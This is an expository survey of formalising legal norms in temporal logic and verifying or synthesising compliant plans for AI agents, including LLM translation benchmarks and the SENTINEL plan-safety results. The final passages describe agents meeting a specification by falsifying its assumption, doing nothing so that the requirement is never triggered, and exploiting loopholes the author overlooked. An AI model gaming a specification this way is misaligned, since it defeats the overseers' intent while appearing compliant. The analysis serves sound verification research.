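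When a rule contains a vague term, a translator can write two formulas instead of choosing a single threshold. The first is satisfied only by clear compliance and the second only by clear violations, so borderline cases satisfy neither. A planner that must avoid borderline cases would use the first, while an investigator looking for definite offences would use the second. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a project with a carmaker and a law firm that formalised 111 German traffic rules in this way.

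### How often people misread LTL

People can write the wrong formula for a rule even when everyone agrees on what the rule means. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such errors. The work began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. A first round with 90 students showed which questions caused trouble. The team then gave a selection of those questions to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

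| Task | 57 students, wrong answers | 29 researchers, wrong answers | 11 students, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate an English sentence into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Translate an LTL formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G ("always"), either at the front or around part of the formula. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused U with the weaker W. Someone who made this mistake with Norm 2 would think the agent can keep unlawful data indefinitely as long as it does not read them.

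These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in ordinary work, because the study team had picked questions that produced many errors and the respondents had little help from software. The 28 percent for researchers rests on only 58 answers, two per person. Some of the "errors" also came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and will switch on.

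### How often language models get it wrong

Language models have made translation cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies for AI agents into enforceable rules for about three cents per policy. A software engineer would cost an estimated $11 per rule. The policies were mostly simple, but 28 percent needed a condition about earlier events and about 35 percent needed an exception ("unless").

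*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its output is equivalent to the formula the user intended, meaning that both are true of the same traces. The intended formula is not directly available, so benchmarks compare the output with a reference formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) makes this comparison for 1,475 formulas. Models failed more often on formulas with deeper nesting or larger automata, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. Some tests also skip the first step of translation, which is identifying the atomic facts in a sentence. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that the translation tool nl2spec requires input in which someone has already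 identified them.

The reference formulas can be doubtful. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks and found that two contained sentences like "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there". The reference formula lets a robot pass through B on its way to A, but Saha and colleagues think "first" rules this out. They removed 31 percent of the items in those two benchmarks because the two readings led to different formulas. In another of the four benchmarks, 76 percent of the test items also appeared in the training data.

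They then turned to Virginia's driving laws, whose sections average 273 words, compared with nine words per item in one of the benchmarks. Four model-based translators produced equivalent formulas for 86.7 percent of the benchmark items but for only 25 percent of the laws. When the translators disagree, at least one has misread the law or the law is ambiguous. Even when they agree, the translation may be wrong, because all four could make the same mistake.

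NeuroSTAR, their own system, uses this disagreement. It converts the competing formulas into automata, finds traces that some formulas accept and others reject, and judges each trace against the text of the law. The models then revise their formulas. For 89 of 106 laws (84 percent), the final formula met a condition that every correct translation must meet. A wrong formula can also meet this condition, so at most 84 percent of the final translations are correct.

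Models do worse when they have to describe a whole system as well as the rules for it. TLA+ is a language for such descriptions, and AI4FM's *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* reports that the best of 30 models wrote a correct specification for only 8.6 percent of 205 tasks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss another benchmark in *The proof is in the spec*, where specifications by frontier models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the program they were meant to describe. The corresponding danger for a plan is that its proof relies on an incomplete description of the agent's surroundings.

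### High scores that do not measure translation accuracy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service, translates a company's written policy into logic and checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from it. Its logic has no temporal operators. Three language models translate each answer separately, and in the strictest setting the service accepts a translation only if all three translations have the same meaning. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) reports a "soundness" of 99.4 percent in this setting.

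Soundness here is the share of *all* decisions that are not wrong approvals. In the test, the service approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly, and withheld approval from 1,510. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives a soundness of 99.4 percent, but 5.6 percent of the approvals were wrong. The service approved only 14.9 percent of the valid answers. A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100 percent. The 99.4 percent figure is useful to a company that wants few false approvals and can accept many refusals, but it does not show that 99.4 percent of the translations are correct.

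Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a model to translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, 23 of whose rules an earlier project had coded by hand. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs against the new rules, which blocked between 94 and 100 percent of the runs that tried to change a record. This block rate is weak evidence that the rules match the policy, because a ban on all changes would have scored 100 percent. The two rules that fired most often require restating the patient's identity and getting confirmation before each change, so many blocks may have been correct, but the evaluation did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do. The policy language, Cedar, also does not keep track of earlier requests, and the researchers leave rules about the order of actions to future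 work.

Other methods attach a statistical guarantee to the translation. Conformal prediction uses a sample of instructions with known correct formulas to decide how many candidate formulas to keep for a new instruction. If new instructions resemble the sample, the set of candidates contains the correct formula with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) breaks a translation into a series of questions and uses this technique to detect uncertain answers. For those, it queries a second model and, if necessary, asks the user.

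*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) objects that a planner needs one formula, and that the usual guarantee does not limit the chance that an accepted formula is wrong. Suppose the candidate sets for 1,000 instructions contain the correct formula 950 times, as promised. If 200 of the sets have only one member, the system passes those 200 formulas to the planner. All 50 misses could be among them, so up to a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* therefore aims to control errors among the formulas it accepts, and abstains on the rest. Neither guarantee covers legal texts quite unlike the sample.

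### Testing the formula

The most direct test is to have people who know the rule label some example traces, and to check that the formula gives the same verdicts. The commonest error that Greenman and colleagues found, a missing G, produces this faulty version of Norm 2:

(hold ∧ ¬authorised) → (¬read U delete)

Without G, the formula applies only to the first step of a trace. The records agent holds nothing at that step, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true of every run. A model checker would then prove that *any* plan complies, including one to collect and read data without a court order. A single labelled trace is enough to catch the error:

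∅, {request}, {collect, hold}, {read, hold}, {report, hold}

In one test trace, the court has refused the request, but the agent collects and reads the data anyway. Someone at the office labels the trace a violation, but the faulty formula accepts it because it lacks the operator G ("always") in front. With G added, the formula rejects the trace, because the agent reads unlawfully held data before deleting them.

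A good set of examples includes compliant and violating traces for each norm, some differing in only one step. It should also include actions in the deadline step and cases for each exception. Recorded behaviour may not contain all of these, so the intersection study added hand-made traffic scenes for every rule.

When there are several candidate formulas, an algorithm can choose the most informative traces. It combines the formulas' automata and searches for a trace that one accepts and another rejects. For the original and repaired versions of Norm 2, the run with a late court order is such a trace. If the office accepts that run, the original formula is wrong, and if the office rejects it, the repaired formula is wrong. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) built ARTEMIS, a tool based on this kind of question, and tested it on five sets of safety-critical requirements. Its translation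 accuracy was 1.57 times that of earlier methods, and it reduced the amount of checking people had to do by a factor of up to 10.83.

#### Vacuity

A formula holds vacuously if it is true only because its trigger never occurs. This can be tested by replacing the requirement with something impossible and checking the formula again. The faulty Norm 2 becomes (hold ∧ ¬authorised) → false, which still holds in every run the model allows, so the part about reading and deleting has no effect. The correct Norm 2 passes the test because some runs contain unlawful data.

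The test's result depends on which runs it covers. If the environment assumption rules out data before an order, the agent's plan never triggers Norm 2, so the norm holds vacuously for that plan even though the formula is correct. Running the test on all behaviours of the model, without that assumption, distinguishes this harmless case from the faulty formula.

Models that translate prose into logic can make a claim vacuously true without warning. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark item with the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translating model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

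#### Consistency and realisability

A set of formulas is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. If no trace does, someone has to change a rule or rank the rules by importance, as researchers have done for traffic law. Consistency is a weak test for an agent, because a satisfying trace may depend on the environment behaving favourably. Realisability requires the agent to have a strategy that satisfies all the formulas whatever the environment does.

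Suppose the office adds a retention rule, "delete nothing until the audit", written ¬delete W audit. This rule is consistent with Norm 2, since a run in which no unlawful data arrive can satisfy both, but the pair is not realisable. If data arrive without a court order, and neither an order nor an audit ever follows, Norm 2 requires a deletion that the retention rule forbids. The office could fix this by exempting unlawfully held data from the retention rule. It is better to find the conflict at this stage than to run a planner and learn that no compliant plan exists.

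#### Reading the formula back

People who cannot read logic can still check a formula if a program translates it back into English. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, built an agent that accepts new rules in sentences beginning "you must" or "you must not" and lists its current rules in English on request. The agent handles only simple formulas with a single G or F. The Amazon service uses fixed templates for its English version because a language model might add something not in the formula.

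*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) automates the comparison for Texas statutes. The method translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two formulas agree. The check misses any error that affects both translations into logic in the same way. The method also treats each rule separately, so it can miss a condition that another section of the statute imposes.

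Legal exceptions are especially hard to test automatically. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), human reviewers examined machine-made formalisations of European data protection law. Some were coherent and ran without errors but gave an exception the wrong scope. Automated checks did not reliably detect these mistakes, so people who could interpret the law had to find them.

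## Filtering the plans an agent already has

Many agents choose a plan from a library that a programmer wrote, or from several that a planning program or a language model proposes. An algorithm can filter these candidates by running each plan's possible traces through the norms' automata and discarding the plan if any trace ends in a non-accepting state. The agent then ranks the remaining plans by cost, speed or usefulness and carries out the best one.

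### Three plans for the records agent

Suppose the court grants a request with probability 0.9 and no data arrive unasked. Suppose also that the office now accepts a report without personal data, so the agent can report without having read anything. Its library contains three plans:

- Plan A: collect, read and report.
- Plan B: request an order, then collect, read and report whatever the court answers.
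- Plan C: request an order. If the court grants it, collect, read and report. Otherwise, report without the data.

The automaton for Norm 1, G(hold → authorised), has two states. It starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to Broken once the agent holds data without an order.

| Plan | Court's answer | Trace after the starting state | Norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not asked | {collect, hold}, {read, hold}, {report, hold} | broken |
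| B | granted | {request, authorised}, {collect, hold, authorised}, {read, hold, authorised}, {report, hold, authorised} | kept |
| B | refused | {request}, {collect, hold}, {read, hold}, {report, hold} | broken |
| C | granted | the same as Plan B's | kept |
| C | refused | {request}, {report} | kept |

Plan A never complies, Plan B complies with probability 0.9, and Plan C always complies. A filter that demands certainty passes only Plan C.

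A filter can use less computation by simulating each plan once and assuming that every action has its expected result. In this simulation, the court grants the request and Plans B and C produce the same trace, so a filter that passes C must also pass B. If the court's decisions are independent, an agent that uses Plan B for twenty reports has an 88 percent chance of breaking Norm 1 at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

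The ranking step can make this worse. Plan B always produces a report based on the data, while Plan C does so only nine times in ten. If the office prefers reports with data, an agent whose filter passed both plans will choose B.

### Plan libraries in belief-desire-intention agents

Researchers first built such filters for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, desires it could pursue and intentions it has committed to. Its programmer usually supplies the plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. When an event occurs, the agent selects a plan whose trigger matches the event and whose condition is true given its beliefs.

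In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues added norms to this selection. Their norms are obligations and prohibitions with conditions that switch them on and off, not LTL formulas. In their example, an agent helps an emergency team during a flood. One plan isolates a high-risk area, evacuates its residents to a second area and sends in emergency services from a third. A norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area.

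In the example, isolating area 1 makes the neighbouring area 2 unsafe. If the agent then evacuates people to area 2, it violates a prohibition that the plan's first step activated. The filter has to update the norms after each simulated step, because checking the plan only against the norms in force at the start would miss this violation. The agent can still use the plan if it sends people to area 3 instead. Meneguzzi and colleagues wanted this finer control because earlier systems removed whole plans from the library.

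Their method assumes that actions always succeed and judges a plan only by the intended effects of its actions. They explain that existing BDI systems had no model of how actions fail. The intended effect of a request is a court order, so their method would accept Plan B.

van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, filter single actions instead of whole plans. They leave the agent's way of making decisions unchanged and add a layer that enforces norms written in a fragment of LTL. Their example concerns robots searching a building together. A robot that has surveyed a room must tell the others before it goes to another room, which is an achievement obligation with the move as its deadline. The layer splits the formula into rules for the present step and the next one, much as the construction of an automaton does. It permits an action only if the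 rules allow it. It can also add an action that the robot's own plans lack, such as sending the message.

van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that no step of any resulting run breaks a norm. An agent that does nothing also satisfies this theorem, and their agent does stop if every available action would break a norm. The layer considers one action at a time, so it can't steer the agent away from such dead ends. They discuss two simple strategies, which are to postpone actions required by norms for as long as possible or to perform them as early as possible. Each can lead to a dead end that a different order of actions would have avoided. Checking whole plans can reveal the dead end before the agent starts.

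### Proving that an agent picks the best plan it has

If every available plan breaks some norm, a filter that discards all violating plans leaves the agent with none. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore proved a weaker property than compliance, namely that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs".

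The same four researchers had described a prototype for unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). In normal operation, the agent controlling the aircraft uses plans that follow the rules of the air. If no plan applies or the ones it has tried fail, it requests new ones from a planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate, and each concern has a numerical rank, higher for more serious violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If plans tie on this, it compares their number of violations at each rank, starting with the highest.

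In one case, the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up for take-off.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, because the worst risk on that route has rank 2. In another case, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines or on an empty public road. Both plans risk a violation of rank 4, but landing in the field also involves one of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

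The proofs concern a third case, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may copy every attempt to avoid it. A model checker explored every order in which the avoidance plans could succeed or fail. For each concern, it used a formula to check that whenever the chosen plan violates that concern, every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds. The researchers left open how well the method would scale.

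These formulas refer to the agent's beliefs about which concerns each plan violates. In the prototype, those beliefs came from simple stand-ins for a planner that the researchers wrote by hand for each case. The proof therefore covers how the agent chooses between plans given these beliefs, but doesn't show that the beliefs are correct. If a planner treats every request to the court as granted, it will list no violations for Plan B, and the agent can then provably choose Plan B as a plan without violations.

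A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed even if the ranks were reversed, so the ranks need to be checked as carefully as the labels. The program printed in the 2013 paper for the brake failure lists them in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for a collision with a manned aircraft. Under the paper's rule, an agent with these ranks would continue straight into the other aircraft. According to the text, the agent turned left, so this is probably an error in the printed listing.

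An agent can also generate the labels by simulation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a robot with a "consequence engine" that assesses the likely outcomes of actions. The robot then selects among the actions using safety and ethical rules. An engine that considered only the most likely outcome would make the same mistake about Plan B.

### Ranking plans by values written in LTL

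In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), Grandi, Lorini and colleagues write values as LTLf formulas, so a value can depend on the order of events, as in "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". In a shorter version of the paper, they note that the 2016 method of Dennis and colleagues uses propositional logic, which has no temporal operators.

Grandi and colleagues sort an agent's values into levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important in Ω₁. Let Sat(Ωₖ, π) be the set of values at level k that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is better than plan π₁ if there is a level k such that

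Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), and Sat(Ωⱼ, π₁) = Sat(Ωⱼ, π₂) for every j < k.

The rule compares two plans at the first level where they satisfy different values. The better plan satisfies every value at that level that the other does, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value there that the other doesn't, neither is better. A second version of the rule counts the satisfied values at each level, so it can compare any two plans, but it treats all values at the same level as equally important.

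In their example, a person blocks a hospital robot that is delivering blood. The robot can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its first value is G ¬dangerous and its second is G ¬annoyed. Its two goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay, and the operator can move these goals up or down the ranking.

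| Position of the goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | ask | ask |
| Between the two values | horn | ask |
| Above both values | horn | horn |

The middle setting suits an urgent delivery. Grandi and colleagues recommend that designers rule out the last setting for this robot, because it ranks the delivery above safety.

Comparing two plans takes only polynomial time. Actions in this framework are deterministic, so each plan produces a single trace, which an algorithm can quickly simulate and check against every value. Deciding whether a better plan exists within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether any plan satisfies every value. An agent can therefore rank a list of plans quickly, but may need far longer to find out whether a better plan is missing from the list.

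Comparing plans takes little computation only if each plan has one trace. If each action can have two outcomes, a plan with ten actions can have 1,024 traces. The framework also defines a plan as a fixed sequence of actions, so it can represent Plan B but not Plan C, which depends on the court's answer. If the model assumed that the court always grants requests, the comparison rule would reveal no fault in B. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that uncertainty about outcomes is common in the real world, and they list deterministic actions among their field's usual simplifying assumptions.

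### Checking plans written by language models

A language model can propose plans for tasks that no programmer foresaw, but those plans come without any guarantee. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such plans against temporal formulas before and after a simulated household robot carries them out. Experts wrote general rules, such as "do not put liquids next to electronics", and a program filled in the objects in each scene.

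SENTINEL has three levels of checks. The first compares the model's translation of each safety rule into LTL with a reference formula. At the second level, the model receives the starting state, the goal and the rules, and writes a plan as a list of subgoals. A checker tests that list against every formula, and a separate search looks for actions that can take the robot from each subgoal to the next. The third level runs the actions in a simulator several times, merges the traces into a tree and checks that every branch obeys the rules.

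The plan checks covered 91 tasks with five plans per task, and the execution checks covered 211 tasks with five runs per task. The models received the rules as LTL formulas and, in these runs, worked from text without camera images.

| Model | Safe plans | Plans that are safe and reach the goal | Safe executions | Executions that are safe and reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.9% | 67.7% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
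| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

The models tested date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how safely newer models plan. The gap between plans and executions is also hard to interpret, because the two tests used different simulators and tasks. The individual failures still show what a plan check can miss.

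If a plan's subgoals include turning the oven on and later off, a reader can see that it obeys G(OvenOn → F OvenOff), but not whether it obeys G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel)), because a list of subgoals doesn't specify the exact position of each object. In 20 of the tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle to a shelf or counter without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. In 100 attempts, GPT-5 produced no run that was both safe and successful. In one run, the program steering the robot moved the candle past a towel, which could not have been predicted from the subgoals.

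Putting the rules in the prompt helped, but the plans still needed checking. The share of DeepSeek's plans that were safe rose from 83.4 percent with no safety rules in the prompt to 96.5 percent with the formulas. In execution, the formulas raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 22.9 to 30.8 percent for GPT-5 but lowered it for the other three models.

The execution check covers only the runs that the simulator produced. If someone tested Plan B with five simulated runs, there would be about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that the court would grant all five requests and the tree would contain no violation. Zhan and colleagues accept this limit because searching all possible states is often infeasible in a realistic simulator.

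SENTINEL evaluates models and does not choose plans for a working robot, but its plan check could serve as a filter. Zhan and colleagues suggest sending each violation back to the model so it can revise the plan.

### When no plan passes, or the plan changes

If Plan C were missing from the records agent's library, a strict filter would reject Plans A and B and return nothing, even though Plan C satisfies both Norm 1 and the goal. An empty result can therefore mean either that the library lacks a suitable plan or that none exists, and the filter can't determine which. Among the systems above, the agent of van Riemsdijk and colleagues stops when the result is empty, the aircraft agent asks its planner for more plans, and the agent of Meneguzzi and colleagues can break selected norms to reach its goal.

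Sometimes no compliant plan exists. One of SENTINEL's printed prompts calls for a plan that ends with the oven on, but one of its safety rules requires any oven that is on to be off later. Read literally, these requirements contradict each other, so a filter would reject every plan the model could write.

A filter's result also applies only to the plan it checked. Shams and colleagues describe an agent that makes a new plan when something interrupts the old one. The new plan starts from the state in which the old one stopped, and the agent's goals and norms may have changed by then. The new plan therefore needs its own check, which must account for what has already happened.

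Suppose the records agent is following Plan B. The court refuses to grant an order, the agent collects the data anyway, and a change in its instructions interrupts the plan. The agent requests an order again, receives one, and now plans to read the data and report. The filter has to resume the automaton for the original Norm 2 from Owing, the state it entered when the agent collected the data, because a late order does not cancel the duty to delete the data. From Owing, reading the data leads to Broken. A filter that restarted the automaton in Clear would miss this violation, because the agent now has both the data and an order.

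Even an unchanged plan can break a norm if the agent carries out another plan at the same time. In the flood example, a plan that evacuates people into area 2 may comply on its own but break the norm if a second plan has just isolated area 1. A BDI agent may interleave the steps of several plans, so a filter has to check the combinations that can occur.

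## Generating a plan that is compliant by construction

A compliant plan may exist even when a filter rejects every plan on its list. A planner that builds its own plans can determine whether one exists, because it searches all the plans the model allows. The search method depends on whether each action in the model has a single outcome, several possible outcomes, or several outcomes with known probabilities.

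### When every action has one outcome

If the court always grants an order and no data arrive unrequested, finding a plan for the records agent is a classical planning problem. Such a problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with fixed effects. Most planners read it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so a norm about the whole trace has to be encoded in the state.

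The usual way to generate a compliant plan is to store the state of the norm's automaton as extra facts that every action updates. Norm 1, G(hold → authorised), needs only one new fact, *broken*. Collecting without an order makes *broken* true, and nothing makes it false again. The goal becomes "a report exists and *broken* is false". This changes the shortest plan from "collect, read, report" to "request, collect, read, report", and an ordinary, unmodified planner finds the new plan. Norm 2 needs a second fact, *owing*, which must also be false at the end. The tool in *Linear Temporal Logic, Planning and Synthesis* applies the same idea to plans that run forever, using an automaton for infinite traces.

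Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, reduced norms to temporal formulas and tried two approaches to planning with them. One treats the formulas as path constraints, and the other translates the norms into the planning domain. Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, criticise a translation that Panagiotidi had published with colleagues. That translation adds an action that checks compliance after each step by going through every combination of predicates. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Krzisch and Meneguzzi consider the method feasible only for small problems.

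Krzisch and Meneguzzi instead check the norms during the search. Their planner extends partial plans from the starting state, lowest-cost first. If no continuation could make a partial plan compliant, they call the violation absolute, and the planner drops the plan. If a later action could still repair the violation, the planner keeps the partial plan but doesn't accept it as finished. Under Norm 2, an agent that has collected data without an order can still repair the violation by deleting them, but reading them makes the violation absolute. Repairable and absolute violations match the states Owing and Broken, respectively, of the norm's automaton.

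Krzisch and Meneguzzi's temporal norms each use a single operator, such as "always φ" or "whenever φ, then ψ within t steps". A norm of this kind can require a deletion after an unlawful collection but cannot also forbid reading the data in between, so the planner cannot handle Norm 2 as it stands. Krzisch and Meneguzzi report run times only as smoothed charts, and all the times shown are below 18 seconds. With norms about single states, three of their four planners ran out of time or memory from about the fiftieth block-stacking problem onwards. The fourth, which searches backwards from the goal, did better on these problems but was slower than forward search in a second test domain, where a norm forbids driving while drunk.

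### When the environment chooses the outcome

When the court can refuse and data can arrive without being requested, the agent needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. The algorithm therefore treats the environment as an opponent in a game, even though the court may not be hostile, because a strategy that works against a hostile court works with any court.

De Giacomo and Vardi divide the propositions into those the agent controls and those the environment controls. The records agent controls its choice of action, while the environment controls the court's answers and the deliveries. Synthesis then takes four steps:

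1. Convert the formula into a deterministic automaton.
2. Use the automaton as the board of a game. In each round the agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the automaton moves to its next state. The agent wins when it reaches an accepting state, where it can stop.
3. Compute the winning states backwards. Win₀ contains the accepting states. Winᵢ₊₁ contains Winᵢ and every state in which the agent has an action that leads into Winᵢ whatever the response. The computation ends when a round adds nothing.
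4. If the starting state is winning, read off the strategy. In a state that first appears in Winᵢ₊₁, the agent takes an action that is certain to lead into Winᵢ. If the starting state is not winning, no strategy exists.

Take the repaired Norm 2 together with the reporting goal:

G((hold ∧ ¬authorised) → (¬read U (delete ∨ authorised))) ∧ F report

Since the agent can report only after reading something, the board combines this formula's automaton with the model. The backward computation finds these positions, leaving out those where the agent has already broken the norm:

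| Added in | Position | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Win₀ | the agent has reported and owes no deletion | stop |
| Win₁ | order in force, data read | report |
| Win₂ | order in force, data held but unread | read |
| Win₃ | order in force, no data | collect |

The next round adds no positions, because the agent cannot read lawfully without an order and the court can refuse every request. The starting position is therefore left out, and the formula is unrealisable if the court may refuse forever.

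Now assume that the court never refuses twice. The board also has to record whether it has refused before, and the computation continues:

| Added in | Position | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Win₄ | no order, one refusal | request |
| Win₅ | no order, no refusal yet | request |

The agent starts without an order or a refusal, so the formula is now realisable in at most five actions. The winning strategy is: *request until the court grants an order; collect, unless data have already arrived; then read and report.*

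This strategy never deletes anything, because the repaired norm lets the agent keep unlawful data without reading it while it waits for an order. Synthesis uses any freedom the formula leaves, including freedom its author overlooked. Under the original Norm 2, the agent would have to delete data that had arrived before the order and would need six actions in the worst case.

Norm 1 with the same goal is unrealisable even if the court never refuses twice, because a delivery can still follow the first refusal. On its own, Norm 1 is trivially realisable on finite traces because the agent can stop before doing anything.

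Whether a rule is realisable also depends on who moves first. In De Giacomo and Vardi's game, the agent moves first in each round, while in other formulations the environment does. A rule that the agent must delete data in the same step that they arrive is realisable if the agent sees the delivery before acting, but not if it has to act first. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) describes this kind of failure as a demand for clairvoyance. Some traces satisfy the formula, but the agent would need to know the future to produce one reliably.

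Solving the whole game can also keep an agent from achieving one goal in a way that makes the next impossible. *Agent Programming via Planning Programs* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina, 2010) describes a researcher who goes to the pub and must then get home without driving, with the requirement that the car also end up at home. Driving to the pub achieves the first goal but rules out the second. In the synthesised plan, the researcher leaves the car at home before going to the pub.

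### What synthesis costs and what solvers manage

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis on infinite traces is 2EXPTIME-complete, and De Giacomo and Vardi later proved the same for LTLf. One exponential comes from converting the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other from making that automaton deterministic. For LTLf, solving the game then takes time linear in the number of automaton states. Baier, Camacho and colleagues (2016) claimed a lower complexity in *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete*, but withdrew the paper two months later because of an error in the proof.

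Finite traces are still easier in practice, because good algorithms exist for making their automata deterministic. For ordinary planning problems with uncertain outcomes, De Giacomo and Vardi's method can skip that step and needs only singly exponential time. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that the worst case rarely occurs in practice.

*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) introduces Cosy, a synthesis solver for finite traces, which outperformed four leading tools on 3,380 problems. Of these, 3,200 were randomly generated, so the result is weak evidence of how Cosy would perform on formulas that come from norms. A "correct by construction" strategy still depends on the solver being free of bugs, and the developers tested Cosy's correctness by comparing its answers with those of the other tools.

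For infinite traces, the tool ltlsynt solved the most problems in the LTL track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, which had 1,586 benchmarks. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) compares it with language models on the 433 benchmarks marked as realisable. A model checker has to verify each controller a language model writes. The comparison leaves out unrealisable problems to avoid confusing the models, so it does not test whether they can recognise when no strategy exists.

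Restricting the formulas can also reduce the computation needed. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* extends finite-trace methods to infinite traces, and its version restricted to past-time operators needs only singly exponential time. The most widely used restriction is GR(1), in which specifications have the form "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees". Each side combines safety conditions with conditions that must hold infinitely often. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), GR(1) is the largest fragment of LTL for which synthesis is known to take polynomial time. The time is polynomial in the size of the game board, which is exponential in the number of variables.

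### When no strategy exists

One remedy for an unrealisable norm is to add assumptions about the environment. Norm 1 and the reporting goal become realisable if the court never refuses twice and nobody delivers data before an order is in force. *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, allows any LTL formula as an assumption, including fairness assumptions such as that an action repeated forever doesn't fail forever. A real court or sender may not behave as assumed, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent does in that case.

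The office can instead weaken the goal, for example by accepting a report that contains no personal data. The repaired Norm 2 then becomes realisable without any assumption about the court. But the shortest winning strategy is to report at once, without requesting an order. If the office wants the agent to try to get the data first, the new goal has to include the request.

When a specification consists of several goals, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* offers ways to satisfy as many as possible. One version maximises the number of goals the agent can guarantee whatever the environment does. Others let the agent use what it observes to achieve more when the environment turns out to be helpful. Counting goals treats them as interchangeable, which is a doubtful way to decide between two norms.

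A third option is a best-effort strategy. If an objective is out of reach now but a favourable response could later bring it within reach, the strategy uses that response when it comes. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* explains that best-effort strategies always exist and that, when winning strategies exist, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Computing a best-effort strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

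A best-effort agent given Norm 1 and the reporting goal requests a court order. If the court grants the order before any data arrive, the agent can then guarantee that it satisfies both. If data arrive first, the agent has broken Norm 1, and no later action can make the formula true. Every action then counts equally as best effort, including reading the unlawful data. An office that cares what happens after a violation therefore has to give the agent Norm 2 as a separate objective.

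### Strategies that win by breaking an assumption

Specifications often have the form E → F, where E is an assumption and F is a requirement. This implication is true whenever E is false, so an agent that can make E false can satisfy the specification without doing what F requires.

Suppose the assumption about the court is F authorised, "an order eventually comes into force", and the specification is F authorised → F report. An agent that does nothing provably satisfies this specification, because it never requests an order and so never gets one, which makes the assumption false and the implication true.

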